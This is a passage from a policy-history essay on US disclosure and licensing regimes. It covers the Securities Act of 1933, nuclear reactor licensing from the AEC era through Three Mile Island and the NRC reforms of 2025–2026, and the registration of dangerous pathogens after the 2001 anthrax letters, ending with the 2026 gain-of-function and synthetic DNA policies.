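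The bill he supported, by Representative Edward Taylor of Colorado, would have made promoters and directors file signed statements for the public to read. Buyers could have recovered their money if a statement was materially false. Landis considered the bill's outline essentially the same as the 1933 Act's, but it never left committee. The House almost unanimously passed a different bill, which would have barred interstate sales that broke the law of the buyer's state, but the Senate never passed it.

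The 1933 Act added a waiting period and a stop order to what the Taylor bill had proposed. It also covered bonds. The Taylor bill had covered only shares, on the theory that swindlers had no use for bonds because they could not promise fabulous returns on them. The Department of Commerce thought the foreign bonds and Washington mortgage bonds of the 1920s had disproved this theory. The losses of that decade therefore changed the content of the law by extending a duty that others had already designed.

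Taylor's bill resembled British law. Parliament required companies to register their prospectuses in 1844, after a committee had investigated fraudulent companies. In 1890 it made directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them. Parliament was responding to a court decision from the year before, in which the House of Lords had ruled that directors were not liable for false statements they honestly believed.

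In a more recent British scandal, Lord Kylsant, chairman of the Royal Mail shipping company, went to prison in 1931 over a prospectus that gave accurate figures for past dividends but omitted that the company had been paying them out of old reserves. *Penal and Injunctive Provisions of the Securities Act*, a law journal note on the American Act, opens with his "famous case". Landis explained that Congress had dealt with the same problem by treating a half-truth as an untruth.

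Banner's survey of three centuries treats a fall in prices as the usual trigger for securities rules, and the 1929 crash helps explain why the United States finally adopted a federal one. But the crash did not create the duty of disclosure. Congress chose from proposals that legislators had been drafting since 1919, mostly in response to small frauds that continued in good years and bad.

### Whether better disclosure would have prevented the losses

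Economists began to question the value of the Act in 1964, when George Stigler of the University of Chicago compared new industrial shares issued in 1923–28 with those issued in 1949–55. He tracked each group's prices relative to the market for five years and concluded that registration had made no important difference to the quality of new securities.

Stigler's figures contained mistakes. According to the legal historian Seligman, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected them and found that the later shares had done better in each of the five years after issue. Stigler's own recalculation gave the same result for four of the five years, although some differences were not statistically significant. The prices of the later shares also varied less. Stigler attributed this to the SEC keeping risky companies out of the market, while Friend and Herman thought investors had avoided those companies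 once they could see the risks. The comparison cannot settle the matter, because Stigler did not allow for dividends or for how strongly each share responded to the market, and the American economy had changed greatly between the two periods.

Benston (1973) examined the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which extended disclosure to regular reports by companies whose shares were already trading. Some companies had published their sales before that law and others had not. If the missing information mattered, share prices in the second group should have reacted when the law required its disclosure, but Benston found no measurable effect. He had earlier dismissed the belief that companies disclosed too little before the 1930s as "folklore", quoted in *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System*. By contrast, a more recent study, summarised in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's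 *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (2020), found that companies' earnings reports became more informative to investors after the 1934 Act.

In *Wasting a Crisis* (2015), Mahoney goes further and doubts that dishonest markets caused the crash. He argues that politicians blamed them because it suited their purposes, and that the resulting laws helped established investment banks more than investors. In *The Historical Need for a Mandatory Corporate Disclosure System* (1983), Seligman replied that the earlier critics had underestimated the evidence of fraud and of excessive payments to underwriters and insiders. He also pointed out that almost none of the Act's opponents in the 1930s had denied the need for compulsory disclosure. They complained that the Act's penalties would stop honest companies from raising money, but the strong market for new securities after the Second World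 War weakened that complaint.

Mahoney and Seligman are partly answering different questions. Seligman's evidence of fraud is a good reason for a disclosure law, but it does not show that fraud caused the crash. Truthful prospectuses would not have prevented the market's 89% fall, because shares in well-run companies with honest accounts collapsed too. The Act also would not have applied to most of the shares traded in October 1929, because their owners had bought them from other investors.

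The Peruvian bonds are a better test, because the sellers knew more than the buyers. Under the 1933 Act, buyers would have learned about Peru's debts, its recent budgets and the bankers' commissions. The Act required foreign governments to report defaults only from the previous twenty years, so it would not have covered Peru's notorious default of the 1870s. Buyers might still not have seen the staff's warnings either. The list of required facts did not include a bank's private opinion of a borrower, and Landis insisted that omitting a fact could create liability only if the list called for it or the statement was misleading without it.

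## Three Mile Island and the reactor licensing that came before it

The accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, 25 years after American companies were first required to submit a safety analysis before building a reactor. The sulfanilamide deaths and the 1929 crash, by contrast, came before the laws that popular histories credit to them. Three Mile Island mainly changed how companies ran reactors they had already built.

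### Reactors under the government monopoly

Nuclear power was a government monopoly from 1946 to 1954. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency with five commissioners that mainly made nuclear weapons. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, the law gave the government ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel reactors and bombs) and of the plants that made or used it. The law also put technical information in a new secret category, "restricted data", and required security investigations of everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors.

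The AEC therefore had to judge the safety of its own reactors, and in the late 1940s it asked a committee of experts led by the physicist Edward Teller for advice. Teller thought that reactors could not become safer by trial and error, as cars and aeroplanes had, because one mistake might endanger a whole city, so the trials had to be on paper. The committee asked each reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to include safety equipment that would prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one, and they judged the analysis inadequate if they came up with a plausible accident that the designers had missed. One engineer told Teller that safeguards ought to rest on experience instead of theory. The engineer resigned after the first meeting, though he officially cited his other duties.

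By 1951 the AEC required a written version of this exercise, called a hazards summary report, for each planned reactor, usually before it decided on construction. The contractor had to provide:

- a description of the reactor, its safety mechanisms and the plan for operating it
- all the known hazards, with the experiments and calculations used to assess them
- an estimate of how much radioactive material a failure might release and what damage it might do
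- information on local water, earthquakes, weather, population and industry

The duty to report hazards before construction thus began as an instruction from the government to its own contractors.

### The two-step licence

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes this mostly to the Cold War. Officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power, and they wanted to show that the technology had peaceful uses.

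Congress hardly discussed safety. The Act repeatedly required the AEC to protect public health and safety but left the standards to the agency. George Norris, a lawyer for the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, took the licensing procedure almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which governed broadcasting, rather than basing it on experience with reactors.

Under this procedure, a company first applied for a construction permit and sent the AEC a hazards summary report. AEC staff reviewed the site, the design, the operating plan and the safety features. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee, reviewed them separately, and the commissioners then decided whether to grant the permit. After building the plant, the company had to satisfy the AEC that the plant met all the safety requirements before it received a licence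 to load fuel and start the reactor.

Reactor licensing was a form of pre-market approval, eight years before Congress required it for drugs. But the standard for a construction permit was fairly loose. Designs were changing too fast for universal rules, so the AEC judged each application separately. It would grant a conditional permit to a company that had not finished its safety research, as long as the company gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". The AEC expected to settle the remaining questions during construction. By then the company might have spent many millions of dollars, which would make it much harder to refuse an operating licence.

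### Why licensing came before the industry

Companies had less reason to fight the conditions in the 1954 Act than those in the securities law of 1933 or the drug law of 1938, because the Act gave them a new freedom instead of taking away one they already had. Some still complained. Alfred Iddles, president of Babcock & Wilcox, which later supplied the reactor at Three Mile Island, thought the licensing provisions would put investors off. But Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that clear rules were the most important condition for the growth of a regulated industry.

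Weapons secrecy also made some form of licensing almost unavoidable. A reactor can produce plutonium for bombs, so the government wanted to know who had one. Even after 1954 it owned the fuel and lent it to the companies, which also depended on government research, so they could not easily refuse to answer questions about safety. The AEC was unusually well placed to ask those questions because it had years of experience with its own reactors when private companies had almost none.

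People knew that radiation was dangerous long before anyone built a nuclear power station. In the 1920s, radium poisoned workers who licked their brushes to a point while painting watch dials, and some of them died. The atomic bombs of 1945 killed tens of thousands of people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. These events count as prior catastrophes in the loose sense, if dial painting and bombing are close enough to generating electricity. Nothing qualifies in the strict sense, because no commercial power reactor was running in the United States when Congress acted in 1954. The earlier deaths help explain why Congress and the AEC were cautious, but not why Congress acted then.

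### The withheld report on the Fermi reactor

Under the 1954 Act, outsiders could read much of a company's application but not the advice the AEC received about it. In January 1956 a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type meant to produce more fuel than it uses, with liquid sodium as its coolant. Engineers had much less experience with fast breeders than with water-cooled reactors. On 29 November 1955 the core of a small experimental AEC breeder had partly melted during a test, after an operator misunderstood a signal and began shutting the reactor down by the slower of two methods.

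On 6 June 1956 the Advisory Committee told the AEC that there was "insufficient information" to be sure the Fermi reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It also doubted that the company could resolve these questions on its proposed schedule. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, added in a letter that new technologies always surprised their designers, often through an apparently trivial detail.

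The AEC kept the committee's report private. On 28 June, while asking a House subcommittee for money, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss said he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony for the Fermi reactor on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant a permit. He wanted to show that private industry was making progress. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, asking Congress for more research money, read out the Advisory Committee's conclusions.

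When the Joint Committee asked for the report, the AEC offered a copy if the members would keep it "administratively confidential", and they refused. The AEC also turned down a request from the governor of Michigan. Its officials argued that publication would make advisers less independent, and that readers would misunderstand one document taken from a long exchange. The officials had a point, since the advisers disagreed about how much more evidence they needed. But secrecy also prevented Michigan, which would have had to deal with an accident, from questioning the decision before the AEC made it.

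On 2 August the commissioners approved a conditional permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. The AEC's staff was more optimistic than the Advisory Committee, and the company had agreed to run tests to answer the committee's questions. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but thought waiting might delay a very important programme.

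Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee and had a personal feud with Strauss, accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings. He proposed to make the Advisory Committee permanent by law, publish its reports on licence applications, and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all of this, so Anderson attached his proposals to a bill that the agency and the industry badly wanted. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, which seemed too little for a serious accident, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant in Illinois unless Congress provided more. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover and included Anderson's reforms. Congress used a similar tactic fifty years later, when it added the reporting of trial results to a bill renewing the fees that drug companies pay.

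Congress therefore opened reactor licensing to the public after a scandal about secrecy in which nobody was hurt. The Fermi reactor later partly melted, in October 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow. The accident injured nobody, but it was the kind of surprise Brooks had warned about.

### The accident of 28 March 1979

By 1979 the AEC no longer existed. Critics had long objected that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. After the oil embargo of 1973–74, President Nixon wanted an agency that could license plants faster, and Congress split the AEC in two. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975.

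Three Mile Island's second reactor was running at about full power on 28 March 1979 when a pump that supplied cooling water stopped, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The reactor shut down automatically, and rising pressure opened a relief valve. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later but stuck open, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. Water needed to cool the core began to escape. The chain reaction had stopped, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produced a great deal of heat.

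The operators did not realise that they were losing water. The NRC notes that they had no clear signal that the valve was open. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators saw a high reading on one gauge, concluded that the system already held plenty of water, and cut the emergency flow to a trickle. The water level fell until it exposed the core, and about half of the core melted. Experts eventually understood the problem and flooded the core, but too late to save the reactor.

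By late morning, state and federal officials knew that the plant had released small amounts of radioactive gas, but they did not know that the core had melted. Two days later Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children to leave the area. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then began to worry that a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor vessel might explode. About 144,000 people left over five days. On 1 April the NRC concluded that the bubble could not burn because the vessel did not contain enough oxygen.

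The measured doses were small. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Natural radiation in the area gives people that much about every three days. A person at the edge of the site would have received less than 100 millirem, according to the NRC text reproduced in Memorial University's *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident*. The reactor contained 66 million curies of iodine-131, and less than 20 curies escaped. Walker and Wellock report that careful studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. In 2003 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims of 2,000 people because they had not shown that they received a dose large enough to harm them.

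Three Mile Island was a near miss, not a catastrophe in the strict sense. It fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than thalidomide does, because the public learned of it at almost the same time as officials. One survey afterwards found for the first time that more people opposed building more reactors than supported it.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost the same accident had begun eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a new plant near Toledo, Ohio. Devanney writes in *A Little Background* that its Babcock & Wilcox reactor was nearly identical to the one at Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977 the reactor's relief valve stuck open because a relay was missing from the control circuit. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was still working up to full power, so its fuel gave off less heat, and the operators closed a backup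 valve in time.

A written report to the NRC followed on 7 October, less than two weeks after the event. At Babcock & Wilcox, the engineers Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn were concerned about how the operators had used the emergency pumps. Kelly wrote a memo on 1 November about guidance for the company's customers, and Dunn later wrote two more. The operators at Three Mile Island had not received the warning when their valve stuck. The NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, a summer 1979 memo, responds to newspaper articles suggesting that the company's analyses could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, or made it much less serious, if they had reached operators in time.

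The NRC had a report on the failed valve, and the manufacturer had its engineers' memos, but neither made sure that the people running similar reactors learned from them. A stricter duty to report to the regulator would not have solved this problem.

The safety analyses that companies filed before construction did not help much either. Regulators and the industry had assumed that a serious loss of coolant would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe, and had paid much less attention to small failures that operators might make worse. Teller's procedure had always had this weakness, because the committee could reject an analysis only if a member thought of a worse accident.

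### What the accident added

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. According to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, the commission reported on 30 October 1979 and mainly blamed "people-related problems and not equipment problems". The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for strict government standards but warned that meeting them did not guarantee safety. It said the industry also had to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

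The companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and promotes better training and management. It keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential, so it adds oversight but little public disclosure. The NRC made the other changes, most of which strengthened existing measures.

| Subject | Before the accident | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
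| Safety analysis | Companies filed one before construction | More research on small failures |
| Public access | Advisory reports and licensing hearings were public | No major change |
| Event reports | Plants sent the NRC written reports | Prompt notification of serious events, and an NRC office to study reports from all plants |
| Inspection | The NRC had some inspectors based at plants | At least two at each site, and the industry's own institute |
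| Operators | Operators needed a licence | Stricter training and tests, and more use of simulators |
| Emergencies | Existing procedures were inadequate | An evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles |

Prompt notification helps officials respond to an ongoing accident, but it would have done little to spread the lesson from Davis-Besse. The new office addressed that problem more directly because its staff compared reports from different plants.

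Emergency planning was the closest thing to a new duty to disclose before a plant could operate. Companies had to prepare a plan with state and local police, fire and civil defence authorities, and the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency would test and evaluate it. The rule covered plants under construction and those already running. Emergency planning became the central issue in long disputes over licences for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire and the Shoreham plant on Long Island.

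Of all the changes, the plan is the one most clearly due to the accident. It would not have stopped the relief valve from sticking or the core from melting, but the confusion over who should leave the area was a strong reason for it, and Walker and Wellock write that Congress pressed the NRC to act.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences after the accident but resumed under the existing system in February 1980, at first only for fuel loading and low-power tests. It issued a full-power licence that August and more than 40 others over the next nine years. Most of the plants licensed in that period had received construction permits in the mid-1970s.

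### The licensing changes of 2025–2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, the order also set deadlines for licensing decisions, with 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for keeping existing ones running. In the order, Trump complained that the government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two new ones had entered commercial operation since. This count evidently leaves out the many plants that opened in the 1980s with older permits. The NRC's rules cannot fully explain the decline, because electricity companies stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident.

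Part of the rewrite began in 2019, when Congress passed a law telling the NRC to develop new licensing procedures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). The commission gave final approval to the resulting rules, called Part 53, on 25 March 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that companies may choose Part 53 instead of the older rules. Under Part 53 they propose their own measures of risk and rely much more on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of failures are and how much harm they would do. This should suit accidents like Three Mile Island better than an analysis built around one broken pipe. But the estimate depends on how complete the list of failures is. Critics of a large government study that used this method in 1975 objected that it had missed many of the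 ways a major accident could happen.

Other changes reduce what companies have to produce for each application. Under a rule that took effect in May 2026, they can rely on the NRC's general findings for up to 100 of 119 environmental issues if their reactor and site meet specified conditions, according to National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026).

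In October the NRC also decided to let companies reuse test data from reactors that they had demonstrated for the Energy or Defense departments. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that companies must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. The rule seems a sensible way to avoid repeating tests, but opponents told the NRC that some of the data might be classified, which could weaken independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still carry out its own reviews, though it will have fewer experienced people to do them. Bradley Crowell, one of the commissioners, told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

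The NRC changed its rules for contested hearings in November 2026. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* explains that NRC staff will no longer have to compile a hearing file, and that parties will not have to disclose unpublished drafts or certain internal communications. Judges must also meet strict deadlines. The NRC dropped a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers, which would have made hearings harder for local groups. The rules apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026. Companies still need the NRC's permission to build, but people who oppose an application may have fewer documents and less time to make their case.

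## The 2001 anthrax letters and the registration of dangerous pathogens

American companies have needed federal permission to build a nuclear reactor since 1954, but until 2002 a laboratory could generally keep anthrax or plague bacteria without telling any federal agency. Congress changed this eight months after somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. It had taken a smaller step in 1996, after an incident in which nobody fell ill.

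### Plague by post

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier in Maryland. He claimed to be buying them for a laboratory. When he called to ask why the delivery was taking so long, the supplier became suspicious and alerted the authorities, who found the vials unopened in his car. Owning plague bacteria was legal unless prosecutors could prove that the owner meant to use them as a weapon. They charged Harris with fraud for lying to the supplier, and he pleaded guilty.

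Harris's purchase was at most a near miss, but it came when people were already nervous about terrorism. In March 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, and in April a bomb in Oklahoma City had killed 168 people. In April 1996 Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, largely in response to the bombing. One section, on pathogens, required the health department to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer.

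The department gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Under the CDC rule, which took effect in April 1997, a laboratory had to register before it sent or received a listed agent. The recipient had to explain what it wanted the agent for, and the sender had to verify the recipient's registration before shipping. *Clinical specimens exempt from CDC regs*, a trade report on the proposal, explained that the rule would cover only shipments of listed agents.

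This rule would have made Harris's purchase much harder, because he had no registered laboratory and the supplier would have had to check. But a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not need to register. Congress had told the department to regulate transfers, where the Harris case had exposed a weakness, but not possession. In May 1999 a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether federal law on dangerous biological agents was adequate, and the Clinton administration proposed tighter limits on possessing them. Congress did not act on the proposal before 2001.

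In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella they had bought from a commercial supplier, and 751 people fell ill. The attack led to no new rule. A register of salmonella holders would have achieved little, because the bacterium is common in food and in ordinary laboratories. But Congress did not control sales of more dangerous organisms either until twelve years later, after a man had bought plague bacteria, although he had harmed nobody.

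### The letters and two new laws

The first anthrax letters were postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. Letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy followed in October. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*. Two of the dead were postal workers in Washington. Investigators needed to know which laboratories held anthrax, but the 1996 law had not given the government a complete list.

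President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October, after the third death. The act made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could reasonably justify, so prosecutors no longer had to prove that the owner intended to use it as a weapon. The people it barred from possessing listed agents included convicted felons, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and anyone whom a court had committed to a mental institution. But it did not require lawful holders to register.

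The U.S. Congress imposed that duty in the *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002* (2002), usually called the Bioterrorism Act, which Bush signed on 12 June. Much of the Act concerned preparations for an attack, such as medical stockpiles. In a law review article, Ryan (2005) counts the lack of restrictions on possessing and using dangerous pathogens among the main problems Congress was trying to solve.

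The letters closely fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and two of the intended victims were members of Congress, which then had to respond. The letters' influence is hard to separate from that of the September attacks, which would probably have led to some law on bioterrorism anyway. Congress had already heard the case for controlling possession of dangerous pathogens in 1999, and the 2001 attacks made it urgent.

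### What holders have to do

The new rules took effect on 7 February 2003, according to the University of Louisville's *Select Agents and Toxin*. They apply to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on the government's list. The CDC rule that set up the system covered registration, security checks on staff, safety and security plans, training, transfers, records, inspections and notifications. The Department of Agriculture runs a parallel system for agents that threaten animals and crops.

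A university that wants to begin studying anthrax must first apply for registration, naming the agent, the rooms that will hold it, the planned work and everyone who will have access. It must also appoint an official responsible for following the rules. The government checks the names against criminal, immigration and other databases to find anyone barred by the PATRIOT Act or suspected of links to terrorism. The university must write a security plan based on the risks at its own site, and inspectors may visit. Even after registering, it needs authorisation before each transfer of the bacteria from another laboratory.

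If a vial goes missing, the university must tell the government and the police immediately and send a written report within seven days. It must also immediately report any release that exposes a worker or spreads beyond the laboratory's containment. Federal regulations exempt hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample, provided they report the finding and then promptly transfer or destroy the agent.

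This is an approval system, so the university cannot start work until officials agree. The information stays mostly inside the government because Congress exempted details of who holds which agents from public records requests. Journalists and neighbours cannot check the filings as investors can check a prospectus.

A pathogen is dangerous whether or not anyone sells it, so the duty to register begins with possession and lasts as long as the laboratory keeps the agent. A laboratory that abandons a project must still account for the bacteria, whereas a drug company that abandons a failed drug can avoid filing a new drug application.

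### A suspect who already had access

The Justice Department closed its investigation in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had died in an apparent suicide in July 2008, before any charges were filed (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*). The department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) relied partly on genetic evidence linking the spores in the letters to a flask in his care. It also cited circumstantial evidence, such as his hours alone in the laboratory at night before the mailings.

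The case against Ivins never went before a jury. At the FBI's request, the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the scientific evidence and published its findings in February 2011. It found that this evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, and other sources remained possible. The reviewers did not examine the rest of the evidence or judge whether Ivins was guilty. In a reply published the same day and listed in the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents*, the FBI and the Justice Department argued that their conclusion rested on the whole investigation. Ivins remains the government's suspect, and a plausible one, but the science does not prove that he sent the letters.

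If the government is right that Ivins sent the letters, registration would almost certainly not have prevented the attacks. The Army institute held anthrax lawfully and studied vaccines against it, so it would have registered. The database checks would not have excluded Ivins, who had no criminal conviction and kept his access to select agents for more than four years after the new rules took effect. An inventory would also have been a weak safeguard, because bacteria multiply and a full set of vials does not prove that nobody has taken a sample.

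In July 2009 a federal judge authorised the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to study Ivins's mental health records. Its report, *The Amerithrax Case*, concluded that his history should have disqualified him from secret work, and that the Army could have found it by following up the records it was entitled to see. Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were, and the panel already knew whom the FBI blamed. But the panel criticised the Army for not using powers it already had, a failure that a new register would not have corrected.

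The government later addressed the risk from insiders. According to a CDC timeline (2015), the FBI's findings about Ivins came in August 2008, followed by presidential orders in 2009 and 2010 and a revised rule in October 2012. The revision, published in the Federal Register as *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), sorted the agents by risk. Laboratories holding the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, had to assess each worker's suitability before granting access and keep watching for problems afterwards. Although it came eleven years after the letters, this requirement addresses the kind of crime the government described much better than the 2002 Act does.

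If the government is wrong about Ivins, registration might have mattered more. A complete list of holders would have given investigators a starting point in October 2001, and background checks might have excluded a different culprit. Someone planning murder would have been very unlikely to register a secret stock, but keeping an unregistered one would at least have been illegal. Registration is therefore easier to defend as a way to reduce the number of careless or unknown holders than as a way to stop the attack that led to it.

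The letters were a catastrophe in the strict sense only if five deaths count as mass harm. They meet the other conditions because the attacks happened in the United States less than a year before the Act and involved the kind of material it controls.

### Bird flu and the laboratory accidents

The select agent rules mainly govern who may hold a pathogen. Apart from requiring separate permission for a few experiments, they do little to control what a registered scientist does with it. The government took up the oversight of experiments in 2011, when a team in the Netherlands and another in Wisconsin submitted papers describing versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between laboratory mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, had paid for both projects.

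No one had been infected. But the government's biosecurity advisers learned of the results when the papers were already on their way to publication. In December 2011 they recommended leaving out important details. Flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause in January 2012. The advisers later accepted revised versions of both papers, and the journals published them that spring and summer.

In March 2012 the government introduced a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that could do good but could also be readily misused. It covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Agencies had to look for such work among the projects they funded and agree on ways to reduce the risks. This moved the first check from journals to funding agencies, which could still change an experiment or refuse to pay for it. A companion policy of September 2014 required universities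 and other institutions to screen their own projects too.

Several laboratory lapses came to light in the summer of 2014. Workers at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent out anthrax samples that they wrongly believed were dead, which may have exposed dozens of colleagues. Another CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it. Staff also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus in Maryland. Nobody fell ill. Registration cannot cover forgotten stocks like the smallpox vials, because laboratories can declare only what they know they have.

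In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such experiments before funding them.

From 2011 to 2017, the government repeatedly tightened its oversight even though the research had caused no casualties. It could do so partly because it was attaching conditions to its own funding, as NIH had done for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. Such conditions do not need a vote in Congress, and a university that wants the grant can hardly refuse them. But they do not bind a company that pays for its own experiments, and a new president can replace them.

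### From the 2024 policy to the end of 2026

By the time of the next revision, people could no longer discuss this research without discussing Covid-19. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident in Wuhan. The later American policies therefore followed either an enormous laboratory disaster in another country or the suspicion of one, which can influence politicians just as strongly.

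In May 2024, the Biden administration published a single policy to replace the earlier ones. It covered many more agents, required extra review for work that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. In a notice that June, quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), NIH defined the dangerous kind as research that could cause disease by making an agent more harmful or more transmissible.

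The replacement took more than fourteen months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven listed outcomes. It also bans funding for research in countries the government considers a concern. A project that only has the potential to produce one of the outcomes may receive money if a new independent review body recommends it. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy no longer relies mainly on a list of pathogens, so scientists must consider the risks of work with any biological agent.

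Scientists first classify their own proposals and must confirm the classification in writing. If the work might qualify as dangerous research, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse the risks before applying for funding. If the funding agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the project from becoming dangerous. The national review body should normally answer within 90 days. If funded work later appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop it immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

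The policy has the same weakness as the 1938 drug law, under which a company decided for itself whether its drug was new. A scientist who sees no danger in a project will not send it for review. The policy offers some protection, because the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and offenders can lose federal research money for up to five years. But distinguishing a "substantial risk" from a mere potential takes judgement, and experts may honestly disagree.

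The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's definitions are so broad that they will obstruct work on infectious diseases. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for spending on safer facilities and training instead. The society represents the scientists whose grants are at stake, but its concern is serious because vaccine research sometimes requires altering a pathogen. The policy allows the development of essential medical products, and how much research it stops will depend on how agencies interpret the exceptions.

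They had not finished doing so by late 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one section and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. NIH announced the policy in July in its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), but had apparently not published its detailed requirements by early December. In August NIH also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards, and invited responses until 19 October in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

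Another policy, on synthetic DNA, followed on 5 November. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, replacing a voluntary system. Like the 1996 rule, the policy makes the seller check the buyer, but it covers material from which somebody might build a pathogen as well as the pathogen itself.

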